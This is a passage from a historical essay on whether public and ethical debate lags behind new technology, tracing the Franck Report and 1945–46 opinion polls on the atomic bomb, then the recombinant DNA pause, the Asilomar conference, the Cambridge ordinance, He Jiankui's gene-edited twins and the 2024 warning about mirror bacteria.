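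The proposal left open a later attack on Japan. After a demonstration, the government could find out what its allies and the American public thought, perhaps send Japan an ultimatum, and then decide. In effect the group was asking for a public debate between laboratory demonstration and first use. The group also argued that if agreement was unlikely, even a demonstration might be a mistake, because rivals would start work in earnest once they knew for certain that a bomb was possible.

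Franck and colleagues expected that, without an agreement, the arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration. They estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to match the United States. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The forecast was impressive, but it does not show that the group was right about what would have prevented the race.

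Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was away, and it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. The Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on atomic policy, had concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

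Four physicists on the committee's Scientific Panel then considered whether a demonstration could replace an attack. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), they replied on 16 June that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) point out in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power, ahead of Hiroshima* that the panel had a different audience in mind from the Franck group. The Franck group wanted to show the bomb to America's allies so that they would trust the United States after the war, while the panel considered showing it to Japan to bring about surrender.

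Using a demonstration to make Japan surrender did have practical problems. Von Hippel and Yoshida calculate that the fireball from a night explosion over Tokyo Bay would have faded to a tenth of its peak brightness in about eight seconds and left no lasting evidence of its power. A blast over forest near the capital would have felled and burned trees across an area three kilometres wide, which officials could have gone to see. Members of the Interim Committee also feared that the bomb might fail, or that Japan might move American prisoners into the target area.

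The panel did recommend telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb in advance. On 21 June, the Interim Committee agreed with the panel about a demonstration, according to OSTI, the US energy department's office of scientific information. The committee settled for having Truman mention to the Soviet Union, at the Potsdam conference, that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon.

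The panel's scientists, among the few people who understood the weapon, added that they had no claim to special competence in political, social or military problems. But the people whom a democracy would normally ask about those problems had never heard of the weapon.

### Two theories of how the public would learn

Some of those who wanted to use the bomb also wanted to educate the public. Arthur Compton, the panel member who ran the Chicago laboratory, objected in a note attached to the Franck Report that if the bomb were not used in this war, "the world would have no adequate warning" of what the next one would bring. Edward Teller, who later did much to develop the hydrogen bomb, took a similar view when the physicist Leo Szilard asked for his support against using the bomb. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, he wrote that the only hope lay in "getting the facts of our results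 before the people", which might convince everyone that another war would be fatal. He thought that using the bomb in combat might even be the best way to inform them.

Szilard circulated a petition to Truman opposing the bomb's use on moral grounds. In Szilard (1945), *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he argued that because Americans were unaware of the choice before them, those who had worked on the project "alone are in a position to form an opinion" and had a greater duty to give it. The petition gathered 69 signatures at Chicago and 67 at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site where the project enriched uranium. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, classified it, and neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

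The scientists disagreed about how to use the bomb. Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, polled staff there in July 1945. Daniels (1945), *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, lists 23 votes, or 15%, for the first option on the ballot, which amounted to using the bomb immediately. About 150 of some 250 scientists voted, according to Gizmodo, and 87% favoured some kind of military use, so both sides could cite the result. These scientists were among the best-informed people on the subject. If they were divided, an informed public might well have been too, and an earlier debate would not necessarily have stopped the attack.

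Secrecy rules kept the scientists from telling anyone who could have put pressure on the government. The public did not read the Franck Report until the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it in May 1946. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) shows that military censors had cut several passages by then. One of the sentences they cut, about the fateful importance of how the bomb was first revealed, contained no technical secret.

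### What Americans thought in the autumn of 1945

The White House announced the bomb sixteen hours after it fell on Hiroshima. William Laurence, a *New York Times* reporter whom the Manhattan Project had brought in to publicise its work, had begun drafting the statement in May, before the first bomb test. Most people therefore first heard an account that the project had been preparing for three months.

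In a Gallup poll on 24–29 August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japan and 10% disapproved, while 69% called the bomb's development a good thing. A *Fortune* magazine poll in November offered more choices. According to *The Quarter's Polls*, a compilation of surveys (Jackson, 1945), 53.5% would have used the two bombs on cities just as the government did, 22.7% wished it had quickly used many more, 13.8% preferred a demonstration first, and 4.5% would have used none.

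Franck and colleagues had expected a different reaction. They knew of polls in which Americans opposed using poison gas even if it would shorten the war, and thought people might feel the same about atomic weapons. They wrote that once people understood what the bomb could do, they were certain to support all attempts to make its use impossible. The August poll doesn't quite refute them, because by then Japan had announced its surrender and the bomb seemed to have brought the soldiers home. Nobody asked the public in June, when people would have had to choose between an attack and a demonstration without knowing how either would turn out.

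Opinion shifted over the following decades. Sagan and Sinclair (2024), in *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, put the *Fortune* question to 2,000 Americans and found that 36.7% said the United States should have used no atomic bombs. They then reminded this group that Japan had refused to surrender and asked what the United States should have done. Fewer than half chose to end the war at once and let Japan keep its government. Some of the others switched to supporting a demonstration of the bomb or further conventional bombing. A single poll question can make moral conviction look firmer than it is, both for the approval in 1945 and for the disapproval in 2024.

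The polls in Jackson's compilation also covered the danger itself and what to do about it.

| Question, with the month of release in 1945 | Answers |
|---|---|
| What is the most important problem facing the country in the next year? (October) | Jobs 42%, strikes and labour troubles 32%, controlling the atomic bomb 2% |
| How much danger is there of someone using the bomb against the United States within 25 years? (December) | A very real danger 59%, slight 24%, none 10% |
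| Who should control the secret of making the bomb? (October) | The United States 71%, the UN Security Council 17% |
| Can the United States keep the secret? (October) | No, others will develop bombs 65%, yes 22% |
| If the world organisation tries to prevent atomic war, which method would work best? (December) | A world government that bans the bomb everywhere and sends detectives to enforce the ban 54%, a world police force with its own bombs 31% |

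Four months after the public learned of the atomic bomb, most people thought the danger was real, but almost nobody ranked it first among the country's problems. This is the gap between awareness and salience. The question about problems covered only the next year, which favoured answers such as jobs and strikes over a danger that might take decades to arrive. Even so, 7% named world peace.

If the same people answered both October questions about the secret, at least 36% of them wanted to keep a secret that they did not expect to last. That combination is defensible, since a lead of a few years may be worth having. But the last answer in the table suggests that many had not thought the matter through. A majority picked a world government with power to ban even American bombs as the method most likely to work, though only 17% would hand the secret to the Security Council. Part of the difference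 is that people can think a method is the most likely to work without wanting it, but the word "secret" probably explains more of it.

### The surveys around the Bikini tests

The fullest study of opinion came in 1946. A committee of the Social Science Research Council planned it, and the Carnegie and Rockefeller foundations paid for it. The committee timed the surveys for June and August, before and after the US Navy exploded atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test them on a fleet of target ships. Researchers used both ordinary polls and long interviews in which people explained their answers in their own words. The 310-page *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs* (Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues, 1947) reports the results. Eberhart (1947), who worked on the interviews, summarised their findings for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

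By August, 98% of Americans had heard of the atomic bomb. Even people who had no interest in world affairs and had never heard of the United Nations knew about it, and nearly all of them described it as enormously destructive. Many were surprised that the Bikini explosions did not sink more ships, but they still thought the bomb was unlike any other weapon.

When asked how worried they were, half the people said not at all, many others said very little, and about a quarter admitted to worry. Eberhart found that only one in seven of those who were not worried reasoned that there was no danger, for instance because only America had the bomb or because nobody would use it. A smaller group felt safe because they were old or lived far from any likely target. The unworried were only slightly more optimistic than the worried about whether other countries would get the bomb and whether America would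 find a defence.

Most of them gave reasons that could apply to almost any distant problem. They said that there was no use worrying about what they could not help, that they were too busy, or that it was the government's job. "I let the government worry about it," one person said. Another compared the bomb to earthquakes, saying that people in earthquake country do not lie awake every night worrying about them. A third, who picked apples for a dollar a bushel, did not see why anyone in that position should think about the bomb.

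These answers are more sensible than they may sound. Worrying all day about atomic war would have distracted an apple picker from work without making him or her any safer. But the answers are a problem for a campaign that relies on telling people how terrible a danger is, because most of these people already knew. Some even took comfort in how terrible the bomb was, reasoning that no government would dare to start a war in which it would be bombed too.

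Public understanding was much weaker than public awareness. A third of people could not say what the United Nations was for, even in words as general as "to work for peace", and neither could a fifth of those who said they had voted in 1944. A large majority of those who did know opposed giving the UN control of the bomb. Their explanations showed that most of them thought this meant handing the secret to foreign countries, and had not understood the idea of an authority that would also stop those countries from building bombs.

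Many people's beliefs also undercut the policy they favoured. Most opponents of UN control had just told the interviewer that other countries would have the bomb fairly soon, but many did not connect this with the question of keeping the secret. Others said that the bomb made peace easier because foreigners feared America, yet expected those foreigners to have bombs before long. Eberhart's explanation is that people can accept a fact, in this case that the American monopoly would end, without building it into the way they think.

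Most people had never accepted the experts' view that there was no defence against the bomb. Only a quarter agreed with it, while well over a third believed that America would develop a defence before other countries had bombs. People had immense faith in American science, and argued that since the scientists had invented the bomb, they could invent a defence.

The surveys don't cover opinion before Hiroshima, so they cannot show what an earlier or slower revelation would have done. They show that concern and understanding can still be low a year after a very large jump in awareness. The Bikini tests put the weapon back in the newspapers but did not raise either. In 1983, ABC showed Americans a fictional nuclear attack in the film *The Day After*.

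### The scientists' campaign

The Franck group had wanted the public to debate the bomb before the attack. After the war, many of the project's scientists tried to start that debate themselves, with some official encouragement. On 17 August 1945 Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, wrote to the government for the Scientific Panel that the nation's safety could rest only on "making future wars impossible". Two months earlier, the panel had seen no alternative to military use of the bomb. It now said it would be happy for the American people to hear its view on the nation's safety.

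For the next two months the War Department asked the scientists to say as little as possible. According to *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, an undergraduate history thesis (Drueding, 2004), they changed their minds about keeping quiet after the department put forward the May-Johnson bill in October, which they thought would give the military complete control of atomic research. By the end of the month, staff from every major laboratory in the project had met in Washington and founded a national federation. Most of them were in their twenties and thirties, and the best-connected senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, stayed out.

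The atomic scientists lobbied Congress while also teaching the public. They gave lectures and radio talks, wrote for magazines, and produced a book, *One World or None*, which Drueding regards as their greatest educational effort. Albert Einstein chaired a committee to raise money. For more than a year, the American press covered the movement almost constantly.

It is hard to say how much the scientists' campaign taught the public. One of its main messages was that other countries could eventually make the bomb. By the summer of 1946 only 2% of Americans said that other countries could never make it, but the figure was already only 4.5% in *Fortune*'s poll of November 1945, when the campaign had barely begun. The scientists' warning that there was no defence against the bomb made less headway. The public also did not agree with them on UN control, the policy the scientists cared about most.

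The scientists had more success with Congress. The May-Johnson bill had effectively failed by December 1945. Senator Brien McMahon then introduced a bill for civilian control, which Truman signed into law in August 1946. Drueding counts both outcomes as victories for the scientists, although Congress tightened the secrecy rules in the process, and critics of the changes risked being called spies. The episode counts against the lag claim in one respect, because the United States had a law to govern atomic energy, passed after a real argument, a year after the public first heard of the bomb, whereas compensation for injured workers had taken about half a century.

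### Why international control failed

In June 1946 the United States presented a plan for international control of atomic energy to a new UN commission. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous stages of atomic work everywhere and send inspectors to check for cheating. No country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first, and it refused to give up its veto. By the end of the year it was clear that the Soviet Union would not accept the plan. The talks continued for a few more years without result.

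Those who think the public learned of the bomb too late can argue that the delay did harm. On this account, secrecy and a surprise attack destroyed trust, as Franck and colleagues had warned, and the American public, with no time to learn what international control meant, wanted to keep the bomb secret. The usual reply is that Soviet and American interests decided the outcome and public opinion hardly mattered.

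The reply is convincing about the Soviet side. Stalin did not have to consult voters, and he would have had to let foreign inspectors into a closed country while only the United States had the bomb. His spies had also told him about the American project well before Hiroshima, so he would not have first learned of it from a demonstration on a barren island. The demonstration might even have confirmed that the Americans had kept a major secret from an ally. Von Hippel and Yoshida doubt that a demonstration and an offer of control would have prevented the arms race, given Stalin's paranoia.

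The argument is less convincing about the American side. Truman's government had reasons to distrust Moscow, and some historians believe it expected the Soviet Union to reject the terms. But a president who wanted to offer better terms, for example by giving up the bombs sooner, would have faced a public that complained to Eberhart's interviewers that the government was already "giving in" too much. Better-informed voters might have given him more room. He might not have used it, though, and Stalin, whose government an American campaign could not pressure, might not have responded.

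Using the same speakers and arguments, the scientists helped change a domestic law that American politicians could pass by themselves, but failed to bring about a treaty that also needed Soviet consent. Public pressure may have had more influence in 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban most nuclear tests.

The movement faded along with the talks. Scientists with left-wing connections found it harder to get the security clearances needed for their work, and the movement's committees began telling members to separate scientific facts from political opinions. By 1950 the movement had essentially shut down, short of money and under suspicion.

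Compton and Teller may deserve some credit for their view that only using the bomb would teach the world what it was. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and von Hippel and Yoshida doubt that a demonstration would have created as strong a taboo as the destruction of two cities did. If they are right, the late and violent revelation did some good as well as harm, though the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki suffered for it.

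## Genetic engineering: scientists who raised the alarm early and set the terms of debate

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg to object to an experiment Berg had not yet done. Berg's group planned to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. They would then insert the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack later described such research as a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (quoted in Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg consulted other scientists, some of whom shared the worry, and postponed that step in the autumn.

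Secrecy had kept the atomic scientists from telling the public what they feared, but the biologists were free to publish their warning and did so within three years. It is the best-known counterexample to the claim that ethical debate lags behind technology. Its reputation is so high that AI researchers chose Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where the biologists had gathered in 1975, for a meeting in January 2017 to draw up principles for their own field.

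### The pause of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA from different sources and joining them. In June 1973, Herbert Boyer told a conference in New Hampshire that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Each plasmid made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic. Two listeners asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the next morning the attendees who were still there voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences and publish the letter. The Academy turned to Berg, who met with a few colleagues for one day in April 1974.

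That July, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for most American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Boyer and Cohen both signed, so some of the signatories would have to stop work of their own.

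In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan found no known violation of the pause. The pause was easier to keep than some later ones because it covered only certain experiments and lasted seven months.

Measured against the five starting points set out earlier, this debate began after a laboratory demonstration but well before first use. The public was not far behind the experts. Berg's committee held a press conference in July 1974, about a year after Boyer's talk, and the first medicine made with the technique, human insulin produced by bacteria, went on sale only in 1982. The lag claim therefore fails on timing here, even if only public debate counts.

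### Four days at Asilomar

The international Asilomar meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from other countries and 21 from the news media. Berg made the final decisions on invitations. Most of the scientists were doing recombinant DNA research or considering it. The journalists could attend everything but had to agree not to publish until the meeting ended. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, thought the meeting lacked "ecologists with a global point of view".

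David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened by telling the audience that if it could not reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to. The lawyers present disagreed. One told the scientists on the first day that the government would ultimately decide, and on the third evening a panel of lawyers warned them that the public was paying for the research and would want a say. One panellist described the lawsuits that might follow an accident and suggested that the secretary of labor might even end up in charge of the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves.

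That morning, participants had also received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The group doubted that molecular biologists could wisely regulate the work alone, and wanted the pause to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

Nobody knew how dangerous any of the experiments were, so the participants agreed to match precautions to their best guess of the risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution.

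| Level | Experiments it covered | Main physical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Hazards that scientists can assess and expect to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low risk | New kinds of organism that should not spread or cause disease more readily than their parents | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, entry for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that throws droplets into the air |
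| Moderate risk | Organisms with a significant potential to cause disease or disrupt ecosystems | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure kept low so that air flows in and not out |
| High risk | Organisms whose effects could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste |

The two higher levels also required biological containment, the use of bacteria and DNA carriers too weak to thrive outside the laboratory. Even if scientists did not know whether a new organism would be harmful, they could make it unlikely to survive an escape. Some experiments remained off limits altogether, including those that used DNA from highly dangerous germs, those that used genes for toxins, and those that grew organisms able to make something harmful in batches of more than ten litres.

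The participants wanted the rules strictest at the start and to change as knowledge improved. Collingridge would have liked much of this approach, since five years later he recommended technologies whose mistakes people could correct cheaply.

The organisers wrote a draft on the last night and put it to the meeting in the morning, with a lunchtime deadline. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, proposed ending the pause and continuing work with safeguards, and an overwhelming majority agreed. Four or five people opposed the final statement. One was James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the pause to end without such categorical restrictions. Another was Cohen, who objected to having to approve a text without seeing the wording.

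### Rules with money behind them

Within a day of the conference, the new NIH advisory committee adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full NIH guidelines followed on 23 June 1976. They sorted experiments by two scales, described in the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, for the most dangerous germs known. Biological containment ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3. At EK2, scientists had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and at EK3 they had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

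The guidelines were not law, but the NIH funded the vast majority of the work and could withhold money from anyone who ignored them. The system still depended on researchers' honesty. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan judges the breach inadvertent at first. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid, and the laboratory's directors announced the result in May without mentioning the first attempt. The public learned of the first attempt from a journalist in September.

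### Cambridge decides for itself

On the day the NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether Harvard should do this research at all. Harvard planned a new laboratory for P3 experiments, and some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, was an old opponent of the university. Time's *DOOMSDAY* quotes him warning that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein." MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records him telling the Harvard delegation at the hearing to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room were laypeople who did not understand the abbreviations.

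After a second crowded hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 work, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. It also asked for a review board.

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the board and explained the choice in a letter, City of Cambridge (1976). Some people wanted supporters and opponents with a few neutral citizens, but Sullivan expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others wanted geneticists. Sullivan rejected that too, because scientists disagreed about the hazards and it would be hard to find any without fixed views. Sullivan instead picked eight residents, including a businessman who had once been mayor, a structural engineer, a nun who was secretary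 to a hospital's board, and a public health nurse. Two others were doctors, one a specialist in infectious diseases, so the board was not made up entirely of laypeople. It could hire consultants, question the universities and inspect their plans.

It reported in December, and on 7 February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to let the research go ahead under the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). The ordinance made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including anyone who did not need NIH money. It also added requirements:

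- P3 experiments had to use bacteria weakened to at least the EK2 standard.
- Institutions had to test the organisms they made for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to detect whether any were living in their workers' guts.
- A city committee would review every proposal and visit laboratories.
- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close the laboratory.
- Nobody could do anything that the NIH classed as more hazardous than P3 with EK2.

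The Cambridge ordinance became law, so the National Library of Medicine's history is wrong to state that none of the legal controls proposed by federal, state and local legislators did.

The board's eight members had probably never thought about plasmids before the summer, but they reached a workable decision by Christmas. It was close to the scientists' position but added inspections and fines. The mayor's talk of monsters helped get the subject onto the agenda but does not seem to have determined the result. This is good evidence that laypeople can understand a new technology if they have time, access to experts and real power. It is weaker evidence about the public at large, since an official chose the members and few cities have two famous universities to question. The board was also asked only whether the experiments might harm public health, which was roughly the question the scientists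 had asked at Asilomar.

### The organisers' case

In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) looked back after twenty years and were satisfied with how it had turned out. Maxine Singer had co-chaired the 1973 conference and helped to organise Asilomar. Scientists had done millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. The rules had been strict at first but had loosened as evidence came in, and by 1995 most of the work was unregulated and good high schools taught it. Berg and Singer thought other regulators could learn from this, since some wait for a disaster before they act and others keep strict rules long after the risk has proved small.

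Nine years later, in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) ranked public trust first among the conference's gains. People believed the scientists because the warning came from those with the most reason to keep quiet, and because reporters had watched them argue.

The safety record is impressive, but it doesn't show that the precautions prevented anything. Berg and Singer accept that the people who saw no danger were right. Early debate therefore led to some delay and some expensive laboratories, to guard against an accident that was never going to happen. The precautions may still have been sensible, because nobody knew this in 1975. Fredrickson even holds that a fair judgement of Asilomar must leave out the later safety record.

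The claim about trust is weaker. Fredrickson describes half a decade of recrimination after the conference, with angry town meetings and attempts to stop the research in court. In March 1977, protesters at a National Academy forum sang "We shall not be cloned". By then, members of Congress had introduced two bills to regulate the research, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. None of the bills passed. Berg and Singer count that as a success, but people who wanted elected representatives to decide might disagree.

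### What the agenda left out

The best-known criticism of Asilomar is *CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* by Jasanoff and Hurlbut, the critics of the "law lag", with the bioengineer Krishanu Saha. The essay objects to Berg's remark that Asilomar had let geneticists "push research to its limits without endangering public health". They argued that this remark assumes scientists are entitled to go as far as they can, and that only a technical danger to health could justify stopping them. In their view, the conference narrowed the question of how people should live with genetic engineering to one about laboratory accidents, on which molecular biologists could claim to be the experts.

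They complained that the agenda explicitly excluded ethics and biosecurity (preventing deliberate misuse). It also left out the release of engineered organisms outside the laboratory. Patents, farmers and food supplies never came up.

The organisers' report lists "ethical and legal concerns" as one of the programme's five subjects, but the lawyers talked mostly about liability and regulation. Berg and Singer concede that leaving out the ethics of engineering plants, animals and people was deliberate. They wrote that time was short and such uses were too speculative to consider. Nordmann later made a similar point in defence of ethicists who keep to real problems.

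The conference's neglect of deliberate misuse is harder to excuse on the grounds that the risk was speculative. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that the treaty banning biological weapons came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, singles out the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against such weapons and could have explained the threat. The Soviet Union, which sent five scientists to Asilomar, was by then building a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. Discussing misuse at the conference would hardly have stopped that programme, but it might have made American biologists less inclined to think that containment had dealt with the danger.

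### Did Asilomar cause the fight over GM crops?

Genetically modified crops went on sale in the mid-1990s. Protesters in several countries tore up test plots, shoppers boycotted the food, and governments restricted imports. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology portrays this as citizens reopening a debate that the Asilomar conference had closed. In that account, American policymakers learned from the conference to think of risk as something that escapes from a laboratory. They then approved the planting of engineered crops with little public discussion, and activists had to sue to make them follow existing environmental law.

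That describes the subject of the quarrel well. As an explanation of why the quarrel happened, it has several difficulties.

In their summary statement, Berg and colleagues warned that large-scale use of the method in industry, medicine and agriculture might create serious problems. They thought it particularly important to learn first how engineered organisms behave outside the laboratory. The 1976 NIH guidelines went further and prohibited deliberate release. Officials later relaxed that prohibition, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration decided to regulate the products of genetic engineering under existing laws. Those officials had twenty years to hold the debate that did not take place at Asilomar.

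The geography doesn't fit very well either. Americans lived most directly under the Asilomar settlement, but the fiercest opposition arose elsewhere. European scientists also helped make the rules. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, show that the European Molecular Biology Organization advised on guidelines on both sides of the ocean. West Germans were also worried about genetics well before they could buy genetically modified crops. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a study of German and American debates, reports that the existential threat from genetics was a widespread topic there in the mid-1980s. Rainer Flöhl, the only German journalist at Asilomar, ended a 1985 book with a warning about the essence of the human being, not about crops.

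Berg found it paradoxical that countries which kept GM food out accepted drugs made by the same technique. If the narrow agenda of 1975 had turned the public against genetic engineering, one might expect people to have objected to insulin too. Patients can see what they gain from insulin, whereas the first GM crops mainly benefited farmers and seed companies. That difference probably explains more of the anger over GM food than anything said at Asilomar. The mad cow disease scandal probably does too, since by 1996 it had destroyed many Europeans' trust in official assurances about food.

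So the conference is unlikely to have caused the fight. A fairer criticism is that it encouraged officials to believe they had already had the necessary debate. For the claim that ethical debate always comes after the technology, this means that people can debate one use of a technology early and another late, and that having held the first debate may make them slower to start the second.

### An ethics budget for the human genome

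When the United States began the Human Genome Project, the effort to read all of a person's DNA, the project's first director, Watson, set aside part of the budget to study its ethical, legal and social implications. Watson had voted against the Asilomar statement. He said he feared that critics would treat the lack of such a programme as evidence that he was "a closet eugenicist". Jasanoff and her co-authors call the programme a defensive move by scientists who needed public money.

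A defensive motive can still produce good work, and this ethics programme started alongside the research and had its own funding. Researchers had years to study, for instance, how insurers and employers might use genetic tests. Congress banned genetic discrimination in health insurance and employment in 2008, five years after the project finished. The programme's weakness was that it could publish findings but had no power over the science or Congress.

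### The edited babies

People began to argue about altering the human germline long before anyone could do it well. The religious leaders' 1980 letter helped prompt a presidential commission's 1982 report, *Splicing Life*. As *Governing with public engagement* recounts, the commission distinguished genetic changes that die with the patient from those that children inherit. By the mid-1980s the NIH committee had announced that it would not "at present" consider proposals for inheritable changes.

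In 2012 scientists described CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that made editing DNA much cheaper and more precise. In March 2015 sixteen scientists, including Berg and Baltimore, and two non-scientists published a call in *Science* to "strongly discourage" attempts to make babies with edited genes while society discussed the matter. One of the eighteen, the lawyer Henry Greely, gave some of the background in Stanford Law School's *Of Science, CRISPR-Cas9, and Asilomar*. Greely thought engineered animals and plants were the more pressing issue, since they could reshape the living world, but he lost that argument. He also thought anyone who tried to make an edited baby without a decade or more of further research would have to be "criminally reckless, or insane".

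The American, British and Chinese scientific academies held an international summit in Washington that December. Its organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. In 2017 a committee of the American academies was slightly more permissive, saying that clinical trials for serious diseases could be allowed in future under strict conditions.

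In November 2018, on the eve of the second summit in Hong Kong, news broke that twin girls had already been born from embryos edited by He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV, but doctors had other ways to keep a father from passing it on that didn't involve editing genes.

He Jiankui was familiar with the debate. He had attended a meeting on the ethics of gene editing in California in 2017. His team published ethical principles for the practice in late November 2018, as news of the gene-edited babies' births broke. Several American scientists had known of the plan or the pregnancy. Some urged him to stop, but none alerted the public.

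Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but set no penalty of their own. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally, and found that his team had forged ethical approval documents. A Chinese law that took effect in 2021 made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. He's experiment came decades after the ethical debate began and fifteen years after the guidelines, but about two years before this law.

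The 1974 pause held without any penalty for breaking it, but conditions later changed. In 1974 the relevant laboratories were few, their leaders knew one another, and most of them depended on the same funders. They also expected the pause to be short and to end in rules that would let them continue. By 2018 a competent team in any of dozens of countries could edit an embryo, He Jiankui had raised money outside the usual channels, and whoever went first could expect fame. Asilomar's techniques, such as keeping weakened bacteria behind air locks, could not be applied to a child. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, had argued a year before the births that the 1975 ban worked because it relied on containment, a strategy that could not be carried over to human genome editing.

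An earlier case had suggested that sanctions mattered. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy, in breach of American rules. He had to resign as head of department and lost several grants. For three years, reviewers of some of his grant proposals also received the report of the investigation. Those penalties came from institutions that employed or funded him. The summits produced statements that no particular person or body had to enforce, and scientists who heard of a violation had no obvious place to report it.

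The debate still had an effect, because it led almost everyone to condemn He at once and gave the Chinese authorities a standard to apply. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced similar plans in 2019, they met wide opposition, and no births followed. One known breach is also a poor measure of how many people the norm deterred. But one breach was enough to change the girls' genes permanently, and a norm that most people respect is not sufficient where a single violation would be a catastrophe.

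The experts still did not agree on a firmer rule. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit called He's work irresponsible but also said it was time to define a path towards clinical trials. In March 2019 a group that included Berg responded in *Nature* by calling on governments to commit to a moratorium. The organisers of the third summit, in London in 2023, declared heritable genome editing "unacceptable at this time".

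### Fifty years on, and mirror life

The most ambitious recent attempt to address a technology's risks in advance concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can make some of the opposite versions, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite versions throughout.

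In December 2024, *Science* published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, in which 38 scientists warned that nobody should build a mirror bacterium. They reasoned that immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, and might not detect a mirror bacterium until it had overwhelmed the body. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. If it found enough food whose molecules have no handedness, it could spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants. The scientists did not think it was enough to weaken the bacterium first, the Asilomar remedy, because someone could undo the safeguard. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and asked funders not to support work aimed at creating one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

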